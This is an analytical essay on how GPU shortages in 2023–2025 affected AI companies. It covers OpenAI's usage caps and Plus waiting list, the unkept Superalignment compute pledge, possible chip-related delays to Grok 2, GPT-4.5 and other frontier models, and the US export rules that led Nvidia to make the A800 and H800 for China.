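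Every item on Habib's list concerned running or adapting models for customers. He did not report that a shortage was delaying OpenAI's next large model. Some coverage was more dramatic than his post. Fortune's headline described a "freakout", while Habib wrote that Altman had been remarkably open. The Decoder's *Great news for Nvidia* reported that OpenAI's models would no longer double or triple in size each year, but Habib had written that they probably would, after much faster growth in the past.

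### Caps, waiting lists and staggered launches

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it limited how many messages subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month version, could send. It warned that it expected to be severely short of capacity. The limit was 25 messages every three hours that spring, and OpenAI doubled it to 50 in July.

In November 2023 OpenAI stopped selling new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. At its first developer conference, it had announced GPT-4 Turbo and a way for subscribers to build their own chatbots. About a week later, Altman wrote that the surge in usage had "exceeded our capacity", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023). Sign-ups reopened on 13 December, when he thanked customers for their patience "while we found more GPUs", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Plus* (2023).

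The waiting list is some of the best evidence that OpenAI lacked GPUs for inference, because for a month the company gave up revenue from people who wanted to pay, which is a lot to lose for any publicity the list brought. Altman did not say where the extra GPUs came from. Microsoft may have installed more, or OpenAI may have moved some from research, which would have left fewer for developing frontier models.

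More visitors were probably only part of the problem. The web-analytics firm Similarweb, quoted by The Decoder, estimated that ChatGPT's website had 1.8 billion visits in May 2023, 1.4 billion in August and perhaps 1.7 billion in October, so traffic just before the conference was still slightly below its earlier peak. But a visit in November could use far more computing than one in May, because OpenAI had released features it had been holding back, which let subscribers submit pictures, generate images and paste in very long documents. OpenAI said that an attack flooding its servers with traffic had also contributed to some of that month's outages.

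A year later, OpenAI was still choosing between products. In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 October 2024, a user asked Altman when ChatGPT's voice mode would be able to see, why GPT-5 was taking so long and when the full version of o1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, would arrive. According to AIwire (2024), he answered that OpenAI was giving priority to o1 and its successors, and that its models had become too complex to release as many things in parallel as it would like. He added that "we also face a lot of limitations and hard decisions" about allocating compute among many great ideas.

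Altman thus acknowledged that compute was limited, but he listed it second, after complexity, and did not say which ideas had lost out. Asked whether compute or safety was delaying Sora, OpenAI's video generator, his colleague Kevin Weil also gave a mixed answer. He said that OpenAI needed to perfect the model, get safety and impersonation right, and scale up compute, according to Drecksler's *Highlights from OpenAI’s Ask Me Anything on Reddit*. The waits for o1 and Sora were short. By early January 2025, both were part of ChatGPT Pro, a new $200-a-month subscription, according to Fortune (2025).

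ChatGPT Pro also showed how hard it is to ration computing with a flat fee. The subscription came with unlimited use of o1. Altman had set the price himself and expected to make money, but in January he said that OpenAI was losing money on it.

Usage limits alone don't prove a GPU shortage. A company selling a flat subscription needs some limit even if it has plenty of GPUs, because a few heavy users can cost more than they pay. In 2024, Anthropic limited how many messages even paying Claude users could send every few hours, and when demand was heavy late that year it made shorter answers the default for some of them. Shorter answers at busy times are better evidence of a shortage, as is raising a limit when new capacity arrives, which OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4.

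OpenAI staggered its launch of GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Sam Altman wrote that the company had wanted to release the model to Plus and Pro subscribers together, "but we've been growing a lot and are out of GPUs". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025) reported that Pro subscribers got it first and Plus subscribers would follow once OpenAI had added tens of thousands of GPUs the next week. Altman blamed growth that was hard to predict, according to Quartz, and called the model giant and expensive.

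Slashdot's *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'*, quoting TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI charged developers $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output for GPT-4.5. These were 30 and 15 times the prices of GPT-4o, its main model at the time. A question with 2,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer therefore cost 22.5 cents, against about one cent with GPT-4o. At those prices, a Plus subscriber's $20 would have paid for roughly 90 such questions instead of 2,000. Prices include a margin and may have been set partly to discourage use, but they help to explain why OpenAI could not switch millions of subscribers to the new model at once. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 but lacked the GPUs to run it for everyone, and it planned to delay access for Plus subscribers by about a week.

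Microsoft had more demands on its GPUs than OpenAI did, because it supplied Azure's customers, its own products, its researchers and OpenAI. While Microsoft was rationing GPUs among its own teams in spring 2023, OpenAI had to slow development, according to *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*, which does not say what kind of development slowed or by how much. If Hood was right to say a year later that the Copilot assistants faced no capacity constraint, Microsoft was protecting its own subscription products and letting some cloud customers wait.

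### Getting more from each GPU

Companies could also serve more users with the GPUs they had. Altman told the London meeting that making GPT-4 cheaper and faster was OpenAI's top priority for 2023, and much of the saving could come from running a smaller model. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Over a model's life, then:

**total compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served**

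For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and using it to process 36 trillion tokens for users takes another 7.2 × 10²⁴. If the developer halves the parameters and doubles the training text, training takes the same compute but inference drops to 3.6 × 10²⁴, so the total falls by 27%. The saving grows as people use the model more, but the smaller model may be somewhat weaker, or need even more text to match the larger one.

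Epoch AI argues that a developer able to trade training compute for inference compute should use similar amounts of each. If it uses far more on inference, some extra training would allow a smaller model and save more compute than it uses. If it uses far more on training, the reverse applies. This gives companies a reason to put GPUs into training even when users are waiting, because a better-trained small model can free more GPUs than its training used. But those GPUs are freed months later, too late to help much during a surge in demand.

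Better serving software helps sooner. To produce each token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory, and for a single user this takes much longer than the arithmetic. With batching, a GPU can handle 32 users together, reading the parameters once to produce 32 tokens in little more time than one. Very large batches make each user wait longer, so the operator has to choose between speed and the number of people it can serve. A service can also save GPU time by storing its intermediate results for text it has already processed. In May 2023, Habib wrote that developers had to resend the whole conversation, and pay for it again, with every new message, and that OpenAI planned a version of the API that would remember it. That would save GPU time only if the API kept the intermediate results rather than just the text.

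OpenAI's prices give a rough idea of how much such methods helped. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost developers $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. By early 2025, GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10. Newer GPUs and stronger competition also lowered prices, so OpenAI's costs may have fallen by less than its prices, but it was clearly getting many more answers from each GPU.

Rationing continued even as answers became cheaper. GPT-4 Turbo was much cheaper than GPT-4, but OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscriptions about a week after announcing it. When each answer uses less computing, a company can lower its prices, raise its limits or add features, and people then use the product more. Efficiency let OpenAI serve far more people, but it did not guarantee more GPUs for research.

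Efficiency has continued to improve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. OpenAI now has its own inference chip and published the first results in August 2026 in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. A chip designed for inference could reduce demand for the GPUs that researchers want for training, although different chips can still compete for the same packaging and memory.

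### The Superalignment pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, OpenAI promised safety research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The computing was for a new Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and the team had four years to solve it for systems much smarter than humans. Leike said 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

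The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only one-fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and nothing it obtained later. If the company had secured 10,000 GPUs for four years, the pledge would amount to 2,000 GPUs for four years, or 8,000 GPU-years. If its fleet then tripled every year, roughly the rate at which Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing, it would use 400,000 GPU-years over the period, and the pledge would be 2% of that. OpenAI also set no timetable, so it could leave most of the computing until the last year.

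The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he added. OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 and moved its members to other research groups, where it thought they would be less isolated.

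Four days after Leike's posts, Fortune published the fullest account of what had happened to the compute. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about six people familiar with the team's work all said that the team never got close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount in the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised each quarter. Researchers could request extra GPUs between revisions, but managers routinely refused this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune.

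One source said that nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first and most of it at the end. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the same source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Fortune's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and some may have been aggrieved about the team's end. Leike confirmed the central point under his own name, that the team had struggled for compute. He did not say in those posts that OpenAI had broken the pledge, so that claim rests on Fortune's sources.

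Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied by thanking Leike and promising to "keep elevating our safety work". They did not discuss the 20% in the passages that Kahn quotes. OpenAI addressed it that summer, after US senators asked in a letter whether the company would honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. OpenAI also said that it had always meant the pledge for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman wrote much the same on 1 August, in a post that NDTV (2024) reproduced.

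The original announcement partly supports this reply. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said many teams would contribute, so it had not promised all the compute to Superalignment. However, it had promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and described the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. By 2024 the promise covered "safety efforts" in general. Counting tests of current products towards the 20% would make the pledge much easier to meet. OpenAI did not tell the senators how much compute it had used so far or for what, although they had asked for a figure if it did not intend to keep the promise.

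The shortage explains why the team's requests were hard to grant. OpenAI was turning away paying subscribers in November 2023, and any GPU it gave to long-term safety research was one it couldn't use to earn money or train the next model. If GPUs had been sitting idle, managers would have had little reason to refuse a team of 25. But the shortage can't explain why the team's share was so small, because a company with half the GPUs it wants can still give a fifth of them to safety research. OpenAI also made the promise during the shortage, weeks after Altman had told the Senate and the developers in London how few GPUs it had, and it based the promise on compute it had already secured.

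The timing also suggests that priorities mattered more than scarcity. Five of Fortune's sources said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Nvidia's sales of data-centre products were rising by about $4 billion a quarter in that period, and OpenAI had found enough GPUs by mid-December to reopen subscriptions. Sutskever, the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute, never came back to work. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would point to scarcity, or at least make the boardroom conflict less important.

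Figures on how often managers refused other research teams' requests for extra GPUs would help most in judging between these explanations. If managers refused every team at the same rate, the safety team was affected by a general shortage. Safety ranked lower if they approved requests from teams working on products. Neither OpenAI nor Fortune's sources have given such figures. OpenAI can also still say it is keeping its promise, because the four years run until July 2027. After three years of growth, one-fifth of its July 2023 compute would be a small part of what it now has.

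## Did shortages delay the training of frontier models?

A chip shortage probably delayed the training of one model near the frontier, xAI's Grok 2, by no more than a few months. The evidence for longer delays is weak. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out about eight months after Microsoft had expected it, but the people who worked on it mostly blamed data, engineering and competing research. Meta and Google seem to have had enough chips for the models they trained.

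A GPU shortage can delay a model's release without delaying its training. For example, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 when it made Plus subscribers wait for access until it had more GPUs. A late training run can be attributed to the shortage only if the developer missed a planned date, someone with inside knowledge said chips were the reason, and there is no better explanation. Developers rarely publish planned dates, so most of the dates below come from executives' forecasts or press reports.

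| Model | Dates | Training chips | Compute (FLOP) | Late? | Did an informed person blame chips? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 (xAI) | Due May 2024, released August 2024 | About 20,000 H100s | 3–7 × 10²⁵ | About three months | Yes, Musk | Unrealistic schedule, work after training |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Due December 2024, released February 2025 | 100,000 H100s | Up to 4 × 10²⁶ | About two months | Not for the missed date | Unrealistic schedule |
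| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Expected mid-2024, released February 2025 | Probably tens of thousands | 0.7–3.6 × 10²⁶ | About eight months | Partly, anonymous sources | Failed design, data, software, work on reasoning |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Still training in April 2024, released July 2024 | Up to 16,384 H100s | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No known missed date | No | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | Announced December 2023, released February 2024 | TPUs, number unpublished | About 5 × 10²⁵ | Unclear | No | – |
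| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | Due 2024, never released | Unpublished | Unpublished | Yes | No | Disappointing results |

Only Meta published how much compute it used. The Grok figures come from the training-time formula, assuming 40% utilisation and training runs of 50–100 days for Grok 2 and four months for Grok 3. The GPT-4.5 range is based on estimates of the run's cost, and the Gemini figure is from Epoch AI.

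### Grok 2 and Grok 3

BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that Elon Musk, in an interview on X on 8 April 2024 with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, said a lack of advanced chips was hampering the training of Grok 2. Musk also said he expected xAI to finish training the model by May. Unlike Altman's remark to the Senate, Musk's statement was about training, and he made it while the training was under way.

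According to Data Center Dynamics, Elon Musk said that Grok 2 took about 20,000 H100s to train and that Grok 3 and later models would need 100,000. He did not say how many GPUs xAI lacked. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s could do the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B in about 56 days. It would take 74 days with 15,000 and 111 days with 10,000. A shortage of a quarter to a half of xAI's GPUs would therefore have added about 18 to 55 days to a run of that size.

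Musk announced Grok 2 in March and planned to release it in May, but in July he postponed it to August, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk delays Grok 2 AI model to August* (2024). A shortage of chips could explain a good part of the three-month delay. But if xAI planned to finish training by May and release the model that same month, it had left almost no time for fine-tuning and testing, so the model would probably have been late even if xAI had all the GPUs it wanted.

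xAI did much of its training on Oracle's cloud, so it depended on how many H100s Nvidia allocated to Oracle and how many of those Oracle could spare. Musk responded by building his own cluster. In May 2024 he told investors that he wanted 100,000 H100s working as a single computer by autumn 2025, according to Gardizy's *Musk Plans xAI Supercomputer, Dubbed ‘Gigafactory of Compute’*.

xAI finished about a year ahead of that date. On 22 July, Musk said that the cluster, in Memphis, had begun training its first model. At the start of September he announced that all 100,000 H100s were online and that the project had taken 122 days, Fortune (2024) reported. Counting back 122 days leads to the beginning of May, although xAI chose the Memphis site only in June, so some of the work must have started before there was a site.

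The speed of this project is good evidence that H100s had become much easier to get, at least for a buyer with enough money. Lead times had fallen to three or four months by early 2024, about as long as xAI took to prepare the building and install the servers. Musk may have ordered some of the chips well before May, which would make the speed weaker evidence. But if H100s had still been as scarce as they were in August 2023, he could hardly have obtained 100,000 so quickly.

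Money was another possible limit on xAI in the spring of 2024. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 12,500 servers, which would have cost between $3.8 billion and $4.8 billion at 2023 prices. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that xAI was trying to raise $3 billion at the time of the interview, which would not have covered the cluster on its own. Musk also had a reason to emphasise chips, because investors were more likely to fund xAI if chips were what it lacked.

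Grok 3 also missed its target. Musk promised that the Memphis cluster would produce the world's most powerful AI by December 2024, but xAI released Grok 3 the following February. Running 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation from the beginning of September to the end of December would provide about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 11 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The true figure may be lower, because larger clusters tend to be less efficient. Even so, xAI had plenty of chips for a frontier model that autumn, so the delay is better evidence that Musk's forecast was too optimistic than that xAI was short of chips.

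### The H100s ordered for Tesla

Musk also got chips for his AI work by taking them from Tesla. In June 2024, CNBC reported on an internal Nvidia memo from December 2023. According to the memo, as quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X*, Musk was prioritizing a cluster at X, his social media company, by redirecting 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 H100s that X had on order for January and June. CNBC calculated that the swap delayed the delivery of more than $500 million worth of processors to Tesla by months. That is about $42,000 per GPU, in line with the per-GPU price of a complete server in 2023.

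Musk confirmed the diversion the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024). He wrote that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. He added that an extension of Tesla's Texas factory was almost complete and would house 50,000 H100s for training its self-driving software.

In a letter to Tesla's board, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) disputed Musk's explanation, arguing that it contradicted his own statements about how badly Tesla needed GPUs. He had been making such statements for a year. Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 he was willing to spend well over $1 billion on Dojo, a supercomputer using Tesla's own technology, because Nvidia could not deliver enough A100s. In April 2024 he told investors that Tesla would go from 35,000 H100s to 85,000 by the end of the year.

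The contradiction between these statements is weaker than Warren thought, because a company can need 50,000 more GPUs by December and have no room for them in January. The planned increase was exactly what the new extension would hold, which suggests that Tesla was counting on the building for all of it. But the memo is harder to reconcile with Musk's account. The swap would have sent some of X's January chips to Tesla about five months before the extension was nearly finished, so Tesla must either have had room for them or been prepared to store them.

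The swap mattered for frontier AI only if xAI trained on the redirected chips. The 12,000 H100s were enough to matter, since they were 60% of what Musk said Grok 2 needed and X received them one to six months earlier than it otherwise would have. But the memo mentions a cluster at X, and xAI did much of its training on Oracle's servers, so these reports don't show how much the swap helped Grok 2. If it did help, Musk sped up one AI project by slowing another, since the swap didn't lead Nvidia to make more chips.

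The episode also shows that a shortage of chips is hard to separate from a shortage of places to install them. According to Musk, Tesla was short of GPUs in July 2023 but had more than it could plug in by December.

### GPT-4.5 and the Orion project

GPT-4.5 is the model most likely to have had a long delay. OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025, nearly two years after GPT-4, and described it as the company's largest model yet (OpenAI, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), the model was known internally as Orion and was the last that OpenAI planned to build solely by the method behind ChatGPT, which relied on ever larger models and more data.

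Whether two years was slow for GPT-4.5 depends on how big a step it was from GPT-4. OpenAI's staff have said that each whole number in the GPT series stands for roughly a hundredfold increase in scale, so a half step is about tenfold. GPT-4 followed GPT-3 by 33 months. At that pace, a tenfold step would take between 16 and 17 months, and GPT-4.5 would have appeared around the end of July 2024. Microsoft had also expected the new model in mid-2024, according to a December 2024 Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. By either measure, it was seven or eight months late.

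The Journal's account relied on anonymous people close to the project. Griffin (2025), in *OpenAI GPT-5 is costing $500 Million per training run and still failing*, retells it at greater length, nearly word for word where the two can be compared. Griffin writes that OpenAI began a run called Arrakis in mid-2023 to test a new design for Orion. It went so slowly that a full-sized run would have taken too long and cost too much. Researchers changed the design and decided they needed better and more varied data than the public internet offered. They hired people to write code and solve mathematical problems, and generated more data with another model, o1. After smaller test runs in early 2024, they began a large run in May and expected it to last through November.

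An earlier report in Fortune (2023), citing The Information, gives a different purpose and different dates for Arrakis. It says OpenAI meant Arrakis to run ChatGPT more cheaply and had scrapped it by the middle of 2023 because it did not meet expectations. Both reports attribute the failure to technical reasons.

If the large run began in May 2024 and was due to take six months, OpenAI was already certain to miss its mid-2024 target when the run started. Most of the delay would therefore date from the preceding year, when OpenAI abandoned or reworked a design, gathered data, and dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive. More than two dozen senior people and long-serving employees left during 2024.

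Once the large run was under way, researchers found that the data was less varied than they had thought, a problem they had not seen in the smaller tests. Starting again would have taken too much time and money, so they looked for more data while the run continued.

Griffin mentions a compute shortage only once. As Orion stalled, OpenAI began working on other products, including smaller versions of GPT-4 and the video generator Sora, and their teams fought with Orion's researchers over limited computing resources. This is evidence that scarcity affected work on a frontier model, but in this account, the fighting started because Orion was already in trouble. Losing GPUs to Sora may have lengthened the delay, though nobody has said by how much.

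The run's size can be estimated roughly from its cost. Griffin writes that the computing for a six-month run can cost over $500 million. At $2–4 per GPU-hour, $500 million buys 125–250 million GPU-hours, enough to run 29,000–57,000 GPUs for six months. Epoch AI estimates that the main training of GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million, or 50–100 million GPU-hours at the same prices. If the GPUs were H100s running at 40% utilisation, the two figures give a range of 0.7 to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten times that falls in the middle of the range.

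### How OpenAI's staff explained the wait

On the day of the release, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, about the gap since GPT-4 (Kantrowitz, 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). Chen answered that the company had been largely focused on reasoning models. Asked about reports that OpenAI had had to stop and restart the training, he said that it did this with all its foundation models, including GPT-4. Chen was promoting a new model and had reason to avoid talk of failed runs, but he did not mention chips, even though a GPU shortage would have been a less embarrassing explanation.

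Altman came closer to blaming compute in an October 2024 Reddit answer, though he put the complexity of the models first. The Information attributed the wait for GPT-5 to slowing improvements from bigger GPT models and OpenAI's turn to reasoning instead.

In April 2025, OpenAI published a video in which Altman questioned members of the GPT-4.5 team about the training. It is the most detailed public account by people who worked on a frontier run in this period. Two sets of notes on the video, *GPT 4.5* and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, use automatic transcription, so their wording may be slightly inaccurate.

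The team had started about two years earlier, knowing that a big new cluster was coming, and spent roughly a year preparing before the main run. This fits the Journal's dates, since a year before May 2024 is just over two months after GPT-4's release. To prepare, the team did several large test runs, and the researchers who designed the model worked for months with the engineers who designed the computing system. One team member said the project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. That is another reason work on reasoning would have competed with it, even with unlimited GPUs.

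Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the compute they needed "was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI had to spread the run over several clusters and change how its software kept track of the model's state. The problem was probably a limit on how many chips OpenAI could use in one place rather than a shortage of chips, since the company evidently had enough GPUs for the run in total. If a single building could not hold or power them all, more GPUs would not have helped.

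Failures were common early in the run because the hardware was new and the engineers did not yet know how it would fail. They also spent a long time looking for a software fault that crashed the job perhaps once every hundred or thousand steps. The fault was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and fixing it resolved several other problems that had seemed unrelated.

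Fixes like these could save a lot of time. The expected finishing date on the team's status tracker moved from two years away to "something tangible". If the run ended up taking six months with the same chips and the same total compute, it went four times as fast as the first estimate assumed, which would shorten the schedule as much as quadrupling the number of GPUs. Some of the improvement may have come from GPUs that were still being installed when the team made its first estimate.

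The team also said that research up to GPT-4 had mostly been limited by compute, but that with GPT-4.5 data had become the tighter limit in some respects. This is direct evidence against the idea that more chips would have produced a much better GPT-4.5. It is weaker evidence about whether shortages delayed the model, because a company may still have to wait months for enough compute to use up its best data.

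The main uncertainty is whether a shortage of GPUs or other parts made Microsoft deliver the new cluster late. If so, the main run would have started late, and outsiders would have seen only a long gap between models. OpenAI has not said when the cluster was due or when it was ready, and *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* notes that it has not published GPT-4.5's size, architecture or training methods either. The year of preparation suggests that the team could not have started much before spring 2024 anyway, but the team may have planned a year of preparation because it knew the cluster would take that long to arrive.

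On balance, a failed design and unsuitable data explain most of GPT-4.5's delay. Competition for GPUs probably added to it, and a late cluster might have too. Nothing that named OpenAI employees have said about the run suggests that it stood idle for lack of chips.

### Meta's Llama 3

Meta had the chips for Llama 3 partly because it had run short before. Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that when Meta began recommending short videos from accounts that users did not follow, it lacked the GPUs to catch up with TikTok. He decided to order enough for that job and then double the order, in case something else came along. He expected the extra GPUs to be useful for training some kind of large model, probably one for recommending content.

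By April 2024 Meta had built two clusters of 22,000 or 24,000 GPUs each for training its biggest models. That month it released the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, while the 405-billion-parameter version was still training. Zuckerberg hoped to release the largest version "sometime later in the year", and Meta released it in July, so it missed no public target. Judging by the GPU-hours it used, the training run for that version took about 78 days.

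Meta lost at most about eight of those 78 days to hardware failures, since its GPUs did useful training more than 90% of the time. A developer with worse recovery software could lose much more time, and could easily blame a chip shortage for the delay, since failures and shortages both make a run longer.

Meta used up to 16,384 H100s for the 405B run, less than 5% of the 350,000 it planned to own by the end of the year. It did not yet have them all in April, and most of its GPUs were in use for other work. Zuckerberg said that Meta used many of them to train recommendation models for Facebook and Instagram, and needed an unusual number for inference because so many people used its services. Still, with that many GPUs on the way, Meta had more choice than most companies about how many to use for its largest model, and was limited more by the size of its clusters than by its total number of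 GPUs.

Scarcity did affect the quality of a smaller model. Meta had expected the 70B version of Llama 3 to stop improving during training, but it was still improving after around 15 trillion tokens. Zuckerberg said more training would have made it somewhat better, but Meta chose to use the GPUs to test ideas for Llama 4 instead. He also said that Meta didn't make some even smaller versions because its GPUs were too busy with the 405B model. A company with ample compute would face such choices too, but less often.

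### Google, Anthropic and Inflection

Google trained Gemini on its own TPUs, so it did not have to wait for an allocation from Nvidia. If waiting for Nvidia's chips was the main thing holding back frontier developers, Google should have gained ground on OpenAI during the shortage.

Google caught up with OpenAI, but slowly. It announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and released Ultra, the largest version, in February 2024. Google trained Ultra on TPUs in more than one data centre but has not published how many TPUs it used. Meta, which depended on Nvidia, released a model of a similar standard 16 months after GPT-4. The two companies began from different positions, so TPUs cannot explain all of the roughly seven months between Google's announcement and Meta's release.

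In late 2024, Google employees said that the next version of Gemini had shown disappointing results and was improving more slowly than expected, even though Google had used more data and processing power, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. OpenAI was reporting similar trouble with Orion at the same time. Because the two developers used different chips and suppliers, a shared difficulty with the training method is a more likely cause than a shortage of Nvidia's GPUs.

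The comparison is imperfect. The packaging shortage affected TPUs too, so Google could also have had fewer chips than it wanted, and it had to divide them among research, products and cloud customers. The employees were also describing how well the model performed, not when its training finished.

The same news item lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus among the disappointing models. Anthropic planned to release it in 2024 but never did. The company has not published how many chips it used for any of its models from this period, and it was well placed to get chips from Amazon and Google. A lack of chips could have contributed to the cancellation, for instance by making a large model too expensive to run for customers, but that would have been a shortage of chips for inference, not training.

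Inflection had ordered enough chips to train a frontier model. It expected to have 22,000 H100s running by December 2023, which at 40% utilisation could have done the computation for Llama 3.1 405B in 51 days. If they arrived on time and Inflection had used them all for one model, it could have finished a run of that size by February 2024, five months before Meta released Llama 3.1. Inflection could not have used all of them for training, because it needed some to serve its users. But it expected to have more H100s than Musk said xAI needed for Grok 2, and it still stopped competing to build frontier models when Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

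### Chips, buildings and power

By the spring of 2024, the heads of two companies with large clusters expected electricity to replace chips as the main constraint. Zuckerberg told Patel that for several years even companies with money could not get as many GPUs as they wanted, but that the shortage was "sort of getting less". He thought Meta would already build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Musk told Tangen that chips had been the main constraint so far and that electricity would be crucial in the near future, according to BTW Media's *Elon Musk says electricity is key constraint for AI development*.

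A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so each of Meta's 24,000-GPU clusters needs roughly 30 megawatts before cooling. Zuckerberg said that many data centres were then between 50 and 100 megawatts, and that a big one might be 150. Each of Meta's clusters would therefore fit in an ordinary data centre, but the 100,000 H100s in Memphis need about 130 megawatts, nearly all the power of a big data centre. A gigawatt, which Zuckerberg compared to a sizeable nuclear power plant, would run roughly 700,000 H100s including their cooling, twice Meta's planned fleet.

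A developer that outgrew its data centres and needed more power could also be delayed much longer than one waiting for GPUs. In 2023 an H100 might take six months to a year to arrive. Zuckerberg said that new power plants and transmission lines could take many years, because they need permits and the lines cross other people's land. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on the growth of training runs over the rest of the decade, and chip manufacturing the second.

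No training run in the table has a documented delay caused by power. Tootoonchian's remark about clusters is the closest to evidence of one, but he did not say what kept OpenAI from putting more GPUs in one place. Zuckerberg and Musk were only forecasting, and Musk then found power for 100,000 H100s within months. In 2023 and early 2024, electricity seems to have had more effect on where developers could train and how large a cluster they planned than on when they finished training.

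Unfinished buildings had a clearer effect. The documented example is Tesla, if Musk's explanation is right, but Tesla was training self-driving software, not a frontier language model. Delays to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are less relevant because xAI and Meta used H100s for their runs and OpenAI began its large run before Blackwell was available.

Delays are hardest to detect when they happen before a training run starts. A developer that is promised 20,000 GPUs for March but receives them in June starts the run in June, and the published training time looks normal. Dated delivery contracts, or the dates on which clusters first ran at full size, would settle most of the open cases, but developers treat both as trade secrets. Musk's complaint is valuable because he made it during a run. Other chief executives may have had the same problem but kept quiet to avoid showing competitors how far behind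 they were.

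## What did export controls add to the shortage for Chinese developers?

For most of 2023, Chinese developers competed for scarce Nvidia chips much as everyone else did. American export rules then barred them from buying the best ones at any price or after any wait. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek still trained a model close to the frontier in late 2024, with an eighth as many GPUs as Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes the lack of chips as the main thing holding the company back, though he partly agrees that scarcity forced it to become efficient.

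### The 2022 rule and the chips Nvidia designed around it

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule's stated purpose was to keep advanced chips out of Chinese military planning, weapons design and surveillance. It required exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and the bureau would refuse most applications by default.

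The rule covered a chip only if its connections to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second and its performance score was at least 4,800. The score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 met both conditions. Its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and its peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

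Nvidia had to change only one of these numbers to keep selling to China. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronews (2022), the A800 was an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The rule also covered chips that a customer could reprogram to reach the limit, which is probably why Nvidia stressed that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Nvidia later slowed the H100's connections too and sold the modified chip as the H800.

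| Chip | Performance score | Connection speed (GB per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to export | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | below 600 | Free to export | Licence needed |

A slower connection matters most in training, where GPUs constantly exchange results, and much less for a small model that fits on one GPU. For about a year, Chinese companies could therefore still buy chips that worked nearly as well as an A100 or H100 for some kinds of work, but less well for large training runs.

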